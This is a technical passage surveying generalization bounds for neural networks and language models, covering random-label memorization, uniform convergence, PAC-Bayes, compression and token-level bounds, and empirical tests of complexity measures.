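Each random label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, h(xᵢ) is the label (+1 or −1) that network h gives input i, and E averages over the random labels. If the best network in the class typically matches 60 percent of the random labels, R is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If some network always matches all of them, R is 1. With two possible labels, the gap is at most R plus a small term for chance, which is about 0.02 for 50,000 examples at δ = 0.05. The bound is about 0.22 when R = 0.2, but about 1.02 when R = 1, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1.

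### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image classifiers can fit random labels. They replaced every training image's label with a random class and retrained the networks with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained without explicit measures against overfitting. The first three networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and the last on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.

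| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks memorized nearly all the random training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Test accuracy was no better than guessing, because the random labels had no relation to the images. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

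A bound that depends only on the class of networks, the images and the number of examples is too loose to be useful here, because it must also hold when the labels are random. On random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.90, so any such bound must allow a gap of about 0.90. The bound is the same for the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. For the two-class version of the problem, Zhang and colleagues expect the Rademacher complexity R to be close to 1.

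The experiment also counts against the reply that training may effectively use only a small, simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple class cannot fit random labels. If the part in use were simple, the training error on those labels would have been high, but it was close to zero.

Explicit measures against overfitting do not solve the problem either. Inception V3 still fitted 91 percent of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) switched on, though AlexNet with weight decay could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, and their small Inception network has 1.65 million.

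### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained weights, such as how far those weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter checked how two of these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each image, until the networks classified 99 percent of the images correctly by a wide margin.

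The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error dropped to about 37 percent of its earlier value and the bounds rose almost fivefold. The bounds divide by √n, but the weights moved further on larger datasets, and the product of the layers' norms (a measure of how much each layer can stretch its input) grew in proportion to n. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images, but they still explain the error poorly because they can rise while it falls.

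### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind all the training-data bounds so far. Such a bound limits the generalization gap for every network in a class. An obvious way to tighten the bound is to exclude networks that training would never produce on the data at hand. Nagarajan and Kolter narrowed the class as far as possible, keeping only the networks that training does produce on typical datasets, and constructed a case in which the bound is still vacuous.

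1. **Data.** Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input in two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D random numbers, with D much larger than n. They follow a normal distribution around zero, and the squared length of the noise part is about 32.
2. **Training.** A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the input for each training example. Its signal weights become 2nu. Its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.
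3. **New examples.** The signal moves the score by 4 in the right direction. New noise is unrelated to the training noise, so it adds roughly zero, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,024 times n, that is 1, and a mistake requires a deviation of four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.
4. **Training examples.** An example's own noise is part of the weights, so it adds about 32 in the right direction.
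5. **Mirror examples.** Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label. The noise then moves the score by about 32 in the wrong direction, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

With D at 1,024 times n, the scores in the direction of the correct label are:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
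| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Mirror of a training example | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The mirror dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A bound with δ = 0.25 must hold for all but 25 percent of datasets, whichever those are. The mirrors of the remaining datasets also have a total probability of 75 percent, so for at least half of all datasets, the bound must hold for both the dataset and its mirror. For almost any of these, the classifier trained on the original has an error near 0 on new data and an error of 1 on the mirror. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it cannot be much below 1, even though every classifier in the class is nearly perfect on new data.

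A second example shows the same effect in a trained neural network. The network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1, both in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities near the training points that rarely affect new data. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

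### Bounding only the harmful direction

Before NeurIPS published the paper in 2019, one of the conference's reviewers called the claim in the title original but did not think it was correct.

The main reply is that the argument works only against two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between measured and true error in both directions (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020, *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*). On the mirror dataset, the classifier's measured error is 1 and its true error is near 0, so the measured error greatly overstates the true error. An assessor worries about the opposite case, in which the measured error is low and the true error is high, and the argument cannot rule out a one-sided bound on that gap. For example, if every classifier in the class has a true error of at most 1 percent, then the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 1 percentage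 point on any dataset.

That reply is correct but less helpful than it sounds, because this one-sided bound assumes the low error that a theory is supposed to explain. Nagarajan and Kolter had already acknowledged that their result does not cover one-sided bounds. They argued that existing proofs are in effect two-sided, including PAC-Bayes proofs, which are usually stated as one-sided bounds.

A one-sided bound can also fail if the class is too broad. Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few useful features and very many junk ones. The smallest weights that fit the noisy training data exactly predict new data almost as well as possible. Yet among all weights of that size or smaller, the largest two-sided gap grows without limit. They suspected that the one-sided gap does too, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved this in 2026.

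Zhou and colleagues narrowed the class to weights that are small and fit the training data exactly, and proved a bound for it that explains the good predictions. Neither condition is enough alone. Requiring an exact fit also deals with the mirror problem, because a classifier that gets the mirror dataset wrong is no longer in the class for that dataset. But the proof covers only linear regression with normally distributed data, a much simpler setting than a deep network like ResNet-18.

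*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) keeps two-sided bounds but applies them to a stand-in for the classifier. In its example, inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier errs only on the exact opposites of its training strings, such as 0110 for 1001. It is almost always right on new strings but always wrong on those opposites, so uniform convergence fails. The stand-in averages over classifiers trained after redrawing some bits of each training string, so it does not retain the exact strings that the classifier gets wrong. With 1,000 training strings of 40 bits each and 20 bits redrawn per string, the paper's formula bounds the classifier's expected gap at about 0.7 percentage points. The method depends on finding a suitable stand-in, which is easy here because Negrea and colleagues designed the example.

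*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) also extends the negative results, with a proof about bounds that depend on the margin, the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest training examples. It proves that, for a high-dimensional linear problem, a family of these bounds stays above a fixed constant on about half of all training sets, even for the classifier with the largest margin.

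These failures are consistent with the classical theorem that, for two-class problems, a hypothesis class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability concerns the problem as a whole, while the puzzle about deep networks concerns one training algorithm on one distribution.

### Bounding only the weights that training visits

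Another group of bounds lets the class depend on the training data. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace the set of all possible weights with the set that training actually passes through. Most of the bounds they cover have the same form, up to constants:

gap ≤ √((complexity of the visited set + its dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n)

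A lower-dimensional set could give a much smaller bound. One bound in the survey, for a set fixed in advance, depends on the set's dimension, which measures how many independent directions it fills. With 50,000 examples and a loss that changes no faster than the weights do, the bound is about 71 for 11.7 million dimensions and 0.07 for ten.

The second term accounts for choosing the set after seeing the data. Without it, someone could choose a set containing only the trained network and claim a complexity of almost zero. Leroux and colleagues describe this term as intractable for the training methods used in practice. The newest bounds replace it by assuming stability, meaning that changing a few training examples changes the visited set only slightly. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies this approach to the attractor, the set of weights in which training eventually settles.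 The guarantee depends on the stability assumption, so an assessor who uses such a bound has to ask what evidence supports it.

The survey also overstates the earlier result. It says Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorize noise. Their proof covers only particular examples, from which they removed every classifier with high error. It also concerns two-sided gaps, whereas the survey defines the gap as one-sided.

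Stability can also replace uniform convergence altogether. If swapping one training example hardly changes a network's predictions, the network's performance on that example cannot depend much on having memorized it. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tracks how a swap affects the predictions during training and derives a limit on the gap. But Katende also argues that in some linear regression problems, predictors fit noisy data exactly and predict well even though this measure of sensitivity stays large. This kind of stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether uniform convergence explains the performance of practical networks, and the evidence supports that view better than the stronger claims on either side.

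### New data from the same source

The held-out bound and the training-data bounds both need independent examples from the source where the network will be used. X-rays are often not independent, because one patient may have several. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, four from each of 2,500 patients. The network is likely to make the same mistakes on images of the same patient, so it is safer to treat each patient's average error as one draw. This reduces n from 10,000 to 2,500 and widens the margin from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

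Neither kind of bound applies to a new site such as Indiana, even with a larger test set from the original hospitals. An assessor who wants a guarantee for a new site needs labelled examples from that site. With one X-ray from each of 1,000 randomly chosen patients there, the held-out bound has a margin of 3.9 percentage points.

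## Tightening the bound with noise, compression and token counts

The finite-class bound is loose partly because it treats all networks alike. A network whose weights have barely moved from their starting values gets the same margin as one that needs every weight set to 32 bits of precision. Newer bounds depend on the trained network itself, and several are well below the error rate of random guessing. But most of them apply to a noisy or compressed version of that network, so an assessor has to check what each bound applies to.

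### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a distribution P, the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q, the posterior. The network draws fresh weights from Q for every input, so it may give two different answers for the same X-ray. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

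L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

Here L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the true error and the training error, averaged over weights drawn from Q. The KL term measures how far Q is from P, as it does in the variational code for probes. If the prior P gives every network in a finite class H the same probability and the posterior Q always picks one network, the KL term is ln|H| and the bound is almost exactly the finite-class bound.

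Most applications use normal distributions. A weight with prior mean w₀ and variance λ, and posterior mean w and variance s, adds

½ ((w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s))

to KL. A weight that keeps its prior mean and variance adds zero. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5, and cutting the standard deviation to a tenth adds 1.8. The bound is therefore small if the network still works when most of its weights are noisy and close to their starting values.

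Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this idea to compute the first useful bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. They then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimize the bound, with a prior centred on the random starting weights. For a network with 471,000 weights, KL was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. The noisy network's training error was 2.8 percent, so the formula gives a bound of 2.8 + 21.6, or about 24 percent.

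A sharper version of the theorem replaces the square root with

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The bound is the largest L(Q) that satisfies this inequality. It is lower when errors are rare, because the frequency of a rare event varies less from sample to sample. For this network it is 16.1 percent.

Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 percent, while the noisy networks' test errors ranged from 3.2 to 3.5 percent. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, KL rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. Still, the bounds for the true labels are several times the actual error, and they do not cover the original networks, which had test errors of 1.3 to 1.8 percent.

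### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained a network on half of the data, centred the prior on its weights, and computed the bound on the other half. The table compares this prior with one centred on random weights, for all ten handwritten digits. The test errors are for the noisy networks.

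| Network | Prior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random weights | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| Fully connected | Learned on half the data | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Convolutional | Learned on half the data | 1.0% | 1.6% |

On CIFAR-10, with 70 percent of the data used for the prior, the best bound was 16.7 percent for a network with a test error of 14.8 percent.

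These bounds are tight enough to use, but mostly because of the learned prior. For the convolutional network in the last row, KL was only about 3, and the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04 percent, the same as the final noisy network. Nearly all the learning took place on the first half of the data, and the second half served mainly as a test set. The bound is therefore a good guarantee of the network's performance, but it does little to explain why training on the first half generalized.

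A language model can also supply a prior. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept the model Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and searched for a prompt for detecting hate speech. They set each prompt's prior probability to the probability that a language model assigned to its text after a short description of the task. With at most 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a test error of 11.2 percent and a bound of 46.8 percent, barely better than the 50 percent error of random guessing. A long prompt chosen only for accuracy had a lower training error, but its bound was vacuous because its wording was so improbable. At the same 90 percent confidence, testing a prompt on 160 held-out examples would give a bound about 8.5 percentage points above the measured error.

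### Describing the network in fewer bits

Compression bounds use a prior that gives more probability to networks with short descriptions. If someone can describe the trained network in b bits, using a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The 2 ln b term allows for descriptions of different lengths. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits) adds about 74 percentage points to the training error. One kilobyte adds about 24 points, and 100 bytes add about 8.

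Rounding alone leaves the description of a network with millions of weights too long, so developers train only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to all the weights. Anyone can recreate the matrix from its random seed, so the description needs only the seed and the rounded list. The bound applies to the network rebuilt from this description. Shortening the list reduces the margin but usually raises the training error, so developers look for the length that gives the lowest sum of the two.

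### Counting tokens instead of documents

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. The bounds so far need independent examples, so the examples have to be whole documents. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so there are too few documents for a useful bound. Even with 100 parameters per document and one bit per parameter, the margin would be √(100 × 0.693 / 2), almost six times the whole range of the loss. Earlier researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds from documents, but only by compressing small GPT-2 models until they wrote ungrammatical text.

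Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, avoided this limit by using martingales, a mathematical model of fair games. A gambler in a fair game may choose each bet after seeing earlier results, but the expected gain from every bet is still zero. If the bets are limited in size, the average gain over many rounds is therefore unlikely to be far from zero. For a language model, the "gain" at each position is the expected loss given the preceding text, minus the loss on the token that actually came next. Its expected value is zero whatever the preceding text was. Azuma's inequality, the counterpart of Hoeffding's for martingales, then gives

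average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of tokens, P(h) is the prior probability of the model, and Δ is the range of the loss. The usual loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix in a small share α of uniform guessing. With α = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, no token has a probability below 0.01/32,000, so the loss cannot exceed 21.6 bits.

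The bounds were computed for Meta's LLaMA2 models, with weights rounded to about two bits each, on a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. "Wrong top guess" is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on wrong top guess |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
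| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, or 0.117 bits per token of data. The margin on wrong top guesses is then √(0.117 × 0.693 / 2), or about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the model with 7 billion weights.

These bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. On another dataset, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 7.6 bits for a small GPT-2 model. The best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, was 10.5 bits.

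The bound averages over the contexts in the dataset and redraws only the next token. If the text contains "The patient was given", the bound covers other words that could have followed, but not a sentence about a different patient. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well just by memorizing the ones it saw. They also estimated the quantity in the bound for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it correlated at 97.9 percent with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence, since almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across these models.

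The restriction matters less when the model is used on contexts that appear in the data. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to suggest changes. Lotfi and colleagues also computed non-vacuous bounds for models of antibody sequences.

### Why the bound improves with scale

If bigger models get worse bounds on the same data, it may seem that theory predicts worse generalization with scale. But developers usually increase the data along with the model. For a given amount of computing power, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied models trained at this ratio. Their bound depends mainly on

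C = (parameters / tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2

and limits the expected loss, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), to

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Σ is the loss variation, which measures how far the losses on individual tokens stray from what the model's own probabilities imply. The √(2C) term comes from mixing in uniform guesses, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights.

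For a typical model, V is 50,000, so ln V is about 11. At three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues take Σ and the quantization gap to be about 0.1 each. The four added terms are then 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, and total about 1.8 nats per token. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. Under Azuma's inequality, the largest term would have been 11 × √(C/2), or 2.6 nats, instead of 1.22. The improvement comes from accounting for variation in the loss, much as the sharper PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when errors are rare.

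Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because its rounding failed. As the models grew, the training loss, loss variation and quantization gap all fell, so the bound improved. But at a fixed number of bits per parameter, C and the two largest terms stay the same. The measured improvement in the gap therefore comes from terms that together add only a fraction of a nat.

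The larger terms shrink only if bigger models store less information per training token. To estimate this information, Finzi and colleagues used the same online code that Voita and Titov applied to probes. They subtracted the final model's loss on each token from the loss during training, then added up the differences. The total grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as many tokens, would contain about a tenth as much information per token. This version of the bound is looser for the Pythia models, and the fitted curves suggest that it becomes tighter only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues do not explain why the loss falls in this way, so the theory still depends on an observed pattern.

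### Certifying the network as it is

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error of unaltered networks. Than and Phan divide the inputs into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and add a term computed from these counts to the training error. The bound depends on how they draw the regions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it is 39.6 to 49.8 percent, and the test error is 23.9 percent. For a large vision transformer, it is 30.0 to 40.1 percent, and the test error is 20.3 percent.

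The theorem cannot be correct as stated. The term it adds to the training error is the same for every network, 26.5 percentage points with the best regions. The ImageNet network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a training error of 4.8 percent. Changing the labels does not change the region counts, so the theorem would bound this network's test error at 4.8 + 26.5 = 31.3 percent, but its actual test error was 99.9 percent. The proof probably goes wrong where it treats the network as fixed while averaging over the data that produced it. The published bounds for ordinary networks do lie above their test errors, but they are not guarantees.

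Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unaltered network by comparing it with a second one, the surrogate, that already has a good bound. Whenever the target network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

error of the target ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement takes new examples but no labels. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8 percent, the bound was 17.4 percent with a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. It was 28.1 percent with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 35.1 percent with a compressed one.

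The method is weakest when the target is much better than the surrogate. If the surrogate is wrong on 15 percent of inputs and the target is always right, they disagree on those 15 percent, so the surrogate's error and the disagreement add up to 30 percent even though the target makes no errors. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. With labels, the same images would have given a much tighter held-out bound of about 7.4 percent at the same 99 percent confidence.

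Surrogates are therefore most useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive, as with X-rays that radiologists have to read. The unlabelled images must come from the same source as the surrogate's data. The disagreement rate is also useful by itself. Bazinet and colleagues showed that two language models that classify product reviews each disagree with a version of themselves rounded to four bits on at most about 2 percent of reviews. Someone who has tested the original model can deploy the smaller version knowing that its error rate is at most about 2 percentage points higher.

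### Bounding whole answers

Users of a language model usually care about whole answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang give a lower bound on the accuracy of such a model. They start from a fixed four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the description has to cover only the changes that training makes.

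Zhu and colleagues train a teacher model without strict limits on size, then train a student to imitate it while changing only a few numbers, which they round to five levels. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of the teachers' accuracy, and their changes were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. With about 450,000 training problems, a change that takes 600 bytes to describe would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 points.

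The model samples each token, so its answers are also random. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the problem and those numbers. Averaging 64 answers per problem made the uncertainty from sampling negligible.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. These margins are useful, but the guarantee covers the student, not the stronger teacher, and only on problems from the training distribution. The proof also requires a base model that does not depend on the training problems, which is hard to confirm when the problems are public and the model was trained on web data. The bound for Gemini prompts has the same weakness.

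The table compares the main results. Error rates are percentages unless it gives another unit.

| Source and method | Model and task | Measured error | Bound | Object certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy: PAC-Bayes | Fully connected network, digits in two groups | 3.4 | 16.1 | Noisy network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues: PAC-Bayes, learned prior | Convolutional network, ten digits | 1.0 | 1.6 | Noisy network |
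| Madras and colleagues: PAC-Bayes on prompts | Gemini 2.0 Flash, hate speech | 11.2 | 46.8 | Deployed prompt and model |
| Lotfi and colleagues: compression, tokens | LLaMA2-70B, next token | – | 58.3 | Compressed network |
| Finzi and colleagues: compression, loss variation | Typical language model, next token | Training loss of 2 nats | 3.8 nats | Compressed, smoothed network |
| Than and Phan: regions of the input | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9 | 39.6, not a valid guarantee | Deployed network |
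| Bazinet and colleagues: disagreement | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 17.4 | Deployed network, through a surrogate |
| Zhu and colleagues: compression | Qwen3.5-4B, four kinds of problem | – | 6 to 11 points above the student's measured error | Compressed student |

### Next-token loss, false statements and harmful actions

A low bound on next-token loss does not limit how often a language model makes false statements, because the loss is an average over all tokens and few of them determine whether a statement is true. Suppose one token in 1,000 does, such as the name of a drug in a medical claim. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2, the loss on that token rises from 1 bit to 10. The average loss rises by only 0.009 bits, which is very small compared with LLaMA2-7B's bound of 4.28.

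The loss also measures agreement with text that people wrote, and some of that text is false. A model that predicted the text perfectly would repeat its errors at the same rate. Many wrong guesses are harmless because they are synonyms of the word in the text. The bound of 47.5 percent on LLaMA2-7B's wrong top guesses is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on its factual errors.

When a model writes an answer, each new token follows text that the model produced. An early mistake can lead to contexts that never occurred in the training data, and a token-level bound does not cover those contexts. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of generated text may matter more than loss on natural text.

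Harmful actions are even further from what the bound measures, because they depend on what users ask for and which tools the model can use. Training a model to behave well in conversation can also loosen the bound. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals, because the chat versions are worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone choosing a model by this bound would therefore pick the version without chat training.

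To bound the rate of false statements or harmful actions, someone has to define the failure and check a random sample of the model's outputs for it. If none of n independent runs is harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs. This bound does not apply to a user who deliberately searches for prompts that cause harm.

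## Checking whether a complexity measure tracks real error

An error bound of 500 percent guarantees nothing, but it could still help a developer choose among 20 versions of a network if the versions that generalize better have lower bounds. Researchers call a number used this way a complexity measure. They compute it from the trained network and its training data, without held-out examples, and expect a lower value to mean a smaller generalization gap. Some measures come from proved bounds with the constants left out and others have no proof behind them, so only experiments can show whether either kind ranks networks correctly.

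### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, with three values each, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination (3⁷ = 2,187 networks). The settings were depth, width, batch size, dropout, weight decay, the learning rate (how large each update to the weights is) and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). They stopped training every network at the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted much of the gap between training and test error.

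Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ between its ranking of the networks and their ranking by generalization gap, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But one setting can dominate this score. A measure that ranked networks by depth and guessed among networks of equal depth would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, which gave 729 groups of three for each setting. They calculated τ within each group and averaged the results over the groups and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this test.

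| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (mainly the product of how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
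| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness measures how easily changes to the weights raise the training error. The version in the table is based on the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error below 10 percent even in the worst direction. Its score of 0.516 means it ordered about 76 percent of pairs correctly, slightly more than an estimate of the true gap with an error of 2 points would.

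The spectral bound ordered about 28 percent of pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would give a score of 0.434, better than the path norm's, but would contradict the theory behind the bound.

The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose a ReLU network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and 2, and the weights out of them are 3 and 0.5. The products are 3 and 1, so the path norm is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. Multiplying the first two weights by 10 and dividing the other two by 10 changes neither the network's function nor its path norm, but it raises the length of the weight vector from 3.8 to 22.4. This invariance makes the path norm one of the more promising measures based on weights.

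### What the average leaves out

Even the best measure in the table scored 0.824 when only depth changed but 0.148 when only dropout changed. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory should hold across all the conditions it is meant to explain, and so judged measures by their worst-case error instead of their average. If a measure is always right in 95 of 100 comparisons and always wrong in the other five, its average error is 5 percent, but its worst-case error is 100 percent.

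They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each comparison involved two configurations that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained ten networks per configuration with different random seeds, which gave 100 pairs, and counted how often the measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger generalization gap. They discarded differences in the gap small enough to be noise. Across about 1.6 million pairs, every measure had at least one comparison in which it got every pair wrong.

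The failures depended on what changed:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but some bounds based on weight norms rose for shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure did well for a change from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Changing the width barely affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter. All measures were wrong almost every time in at least one of them.

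The worst case is a harsh standard, since a measure fails if it gets one comparison wrong among thousands. A developer who plans to vary only the learning rate can reasonably ignore failures on depth. The results also depend on which networks are compared. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most of the networks in the first study used dropout and those in the second did not, which may partly explain the difference.

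How well a measure ranks networks can also depend on the test images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted or slightly altered copies. Some measures that ranked networks well on clean images did worse on the altered ones, and others did better. No family of measures was reliable throughout. The altered images keep the same objects and labels, so the study doesn't show how well any measure would rank networks on images from a new hospital, for example.

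A network with a smaller gap can still have a higher error. For example, a network with 70 percent accuracy on training images and 60 percent on altered images has a gap of 10 points. Another with 100 and 75 percent has a gap of 25 points but makes fewer mistakes.

### Why no formula can be tight for every task

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that better formulas can improve estimates of true error only up to a point. Their first theorem covers any formula that depends only on the training set, the trained network and the class of networks it came from. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such formula can reliably come within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error for every training algorithm and data distribution.

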